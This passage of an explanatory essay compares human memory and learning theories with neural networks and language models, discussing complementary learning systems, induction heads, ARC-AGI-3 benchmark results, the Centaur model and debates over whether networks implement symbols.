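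In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences in patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory does not disturb older ones. The cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, for example during sleep, and these mix with reminders of what the cortex already knows. On this theory, the diner could remember her first evening at Legal Seafood immediately, while her general expectation about restaurants hardly changed.

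They showed the advantage of mixing new examples with old ones, using a network that already knew some facts about animals and plants. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier examples, the network learned more slowly but lost almost none of its old knowledge.

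The theory, known as complementary learning systems, also fits evidence from animals and patients. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that are active together while the rat explores tend to be active together again when it sleeps, and amnesia often affects recent memories more than old ones. A 2007 finding by Dorothy Tse and colleagues was harder to explain. Rats that knew where several flavours of food were buried could learn new flavours and places in a single trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. McClelland later showed that a network can also learn quickly, without much interference, when new information fits what it has already learned. A diner who knows several pay-first restaurants might therefore learn about another much faster than she learned about the first.

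The two systems resemble Soar's separate stores for episodes and facts. Unlike Soar, the theory explains why a mind would need both, and neither system has to contain explicit sentences. The theory does not specify how the brain chooses what to replay, so it does not yet predict how many prepaid meals are needed to change the diner's general expectation.

### Learning without changing the weights

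A language model can also take in new information without changing its weights. A transformer divides a text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for one piece using information from the others. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment. Attention then uses the word "baseball" earlier in the text to shift them toward the equipment.

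If the diner tells a language model that Legal Seafood takes payment first and later asks when to get out her purse, attention can carry the information from her remark to her question. Some parts of a transformer, called induction heads, specialise in this sort of copying. When something from earlier in the text appears again, they find what followed it the first time and make the model more likely to produce that next. They do this largely regardless of what the text is about, which makes them somewhat like a rule with a variable.

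Griffiths and colleagues attribute this to meta-learning. Training to predict enormous amounts of varied text teaches the model, in effect, how to learn from whatever text it receives. But the model can use the new information only while it remains in the prompt or in notes that the model can read again.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can learn during a task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes it as a collection of simple games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the effects of each action. The score for a level is

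(actions the human baseline needs ÷ actions the system needs)²

with a limit on how much credit a system can get for beating the baseline. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores only 1%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it, so even a system that matches the baseline is not matching every person.

The best systems went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores in about six months. These scores come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the dated list in ARC Prize's *Results*.

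| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory affects performance. In the standard test, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other test, it also keeps a hidden record of its earlier reasoning and a compressed version of long conversations. The November scores probably come from the second kind of test, since GPT-6 is listed there at 99.95%.

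When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This reverses the result of Tsividis and colleagues, whose older network needed far more experience than people to learn video games. Slow learning of unfamiliar games therefore no longer distinguishes networks from people and explicit theories.

Astra also wrote its own symbolic notation. One short, single-line note recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed a game's rules or a sequence of planned moves. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic model of each game. A supporter of symbols can point out that explicit structures helped the network do well, but the network itself invented the notation, selected what to record and interpreted it, which programmers usually do for symbolic models.

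The score measures only what happens during the game, not what the system learned beforehand. The foundation suspects that companies prepared some models for its two earlier benchmarks by training them on large numbers of similar puzzles. For example, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numerical code for colours even though its instructions did not mention it. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that a network can learn a new system of rules quickly, but they do not show that it can acquire this ability with as little experience as a child has.

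### Centaur and the value of prediction

Most of these networks were built to perform well, not to reproduce human behaviour. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they built to reproduce it. They trained the model further on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. In almost every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models. It still predicted choices well when the stories used in the experiments were changed, such as when magic carpets replaced spaceships.

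Critics doubted that these predictions explain anything. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, whereas most people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and found that Centaur often still gave the answer to the original question. This suggests that it sometimes relied on regularities in the data instead of understanding the task.

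Binz and colleagues can reply that a model may be useful before anyone understands it. Researchers can use Centaur to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a simpler theory has missed. Binz and colleagues found choices that Centaur predicted correctly but an existing theory of decision-making did not, and then improved the theory. This is a good use of prediction, but the explanation came from the improved theory. Griffiths and colleagues also say that fitting language models to human choices does not guarantee any insight into how people think.

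The digit test is especially damaging to Centaur as a theory of learning. Centaur has the whole experiment in its prompt, so it need not forget anything. It can learn to predict the choices of people who forget, but it keeps information very differently from the way they do.

### Implementing, approximating or replacing symbols

The success of networks is compatible with three conclusions about symbols. The first is that networks implement them, meaning that a network contains stable patterns that function as symbols and combines them according to their structure. A symbolic model would then correctly describe the network at the algorithmic level, and the weights would carry out the algorithm. LISA fits this description because its designers built it to. Language models may partly fit it. Keller and Eisenmann report that such models have developed symbolic representations that nobody built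 into them, and induction heads can copy a word without depending much on what it means.

The second conclusion is that networks only approximate symbolic systems. On this view, rules describe the ideal solution to a problem, and networks depart from it in ways that the rules do not predict. Griffiths and colleagues favour this view of people as well as machines. People and networks are both worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with real-world knowledge. Researchers have also found a group of components in a language model that identifies who received something. If a sentence describes John and Mary at a shop and ends with John giving someone a drink, these components lead the model to name Mary. Small changes in the grammar stop them from working, which would not happen if they followed a general rule about givers and receivers.

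The third conclusion is that networks replace symbols, so a good theory of thinking would not mention symbols at all. This is the hardest to defend, because even critics of symbolic models use symbolic descriptions to explain what networks learn. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends a more moderate version, in which symbols are mainly tools outside the head, such as written equations, that people and networks learn to use and partly internalise. As evidence, it compares two DeepMind systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a system that reasoned in a strict formal language reached the silver-medal standard after people translated the problems into that language. In 2025, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. A formal language was evidently unnecessary for that performance, but the second system still reasoned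 in words, which are also symbols.

Behaviour alone rarely separates the first two conclusions. LeGris and colleagues could reproduce the mistakes of both people and networks with short programs, although neither need contain such a program. The difference should appear inside the diner's head. If she implements symbols, the same pattern should represent paying whether she thinks customers pay before or after they eat. If she only approximates them, that pattern may vary with the restaurant, the wording and the smell of fish.
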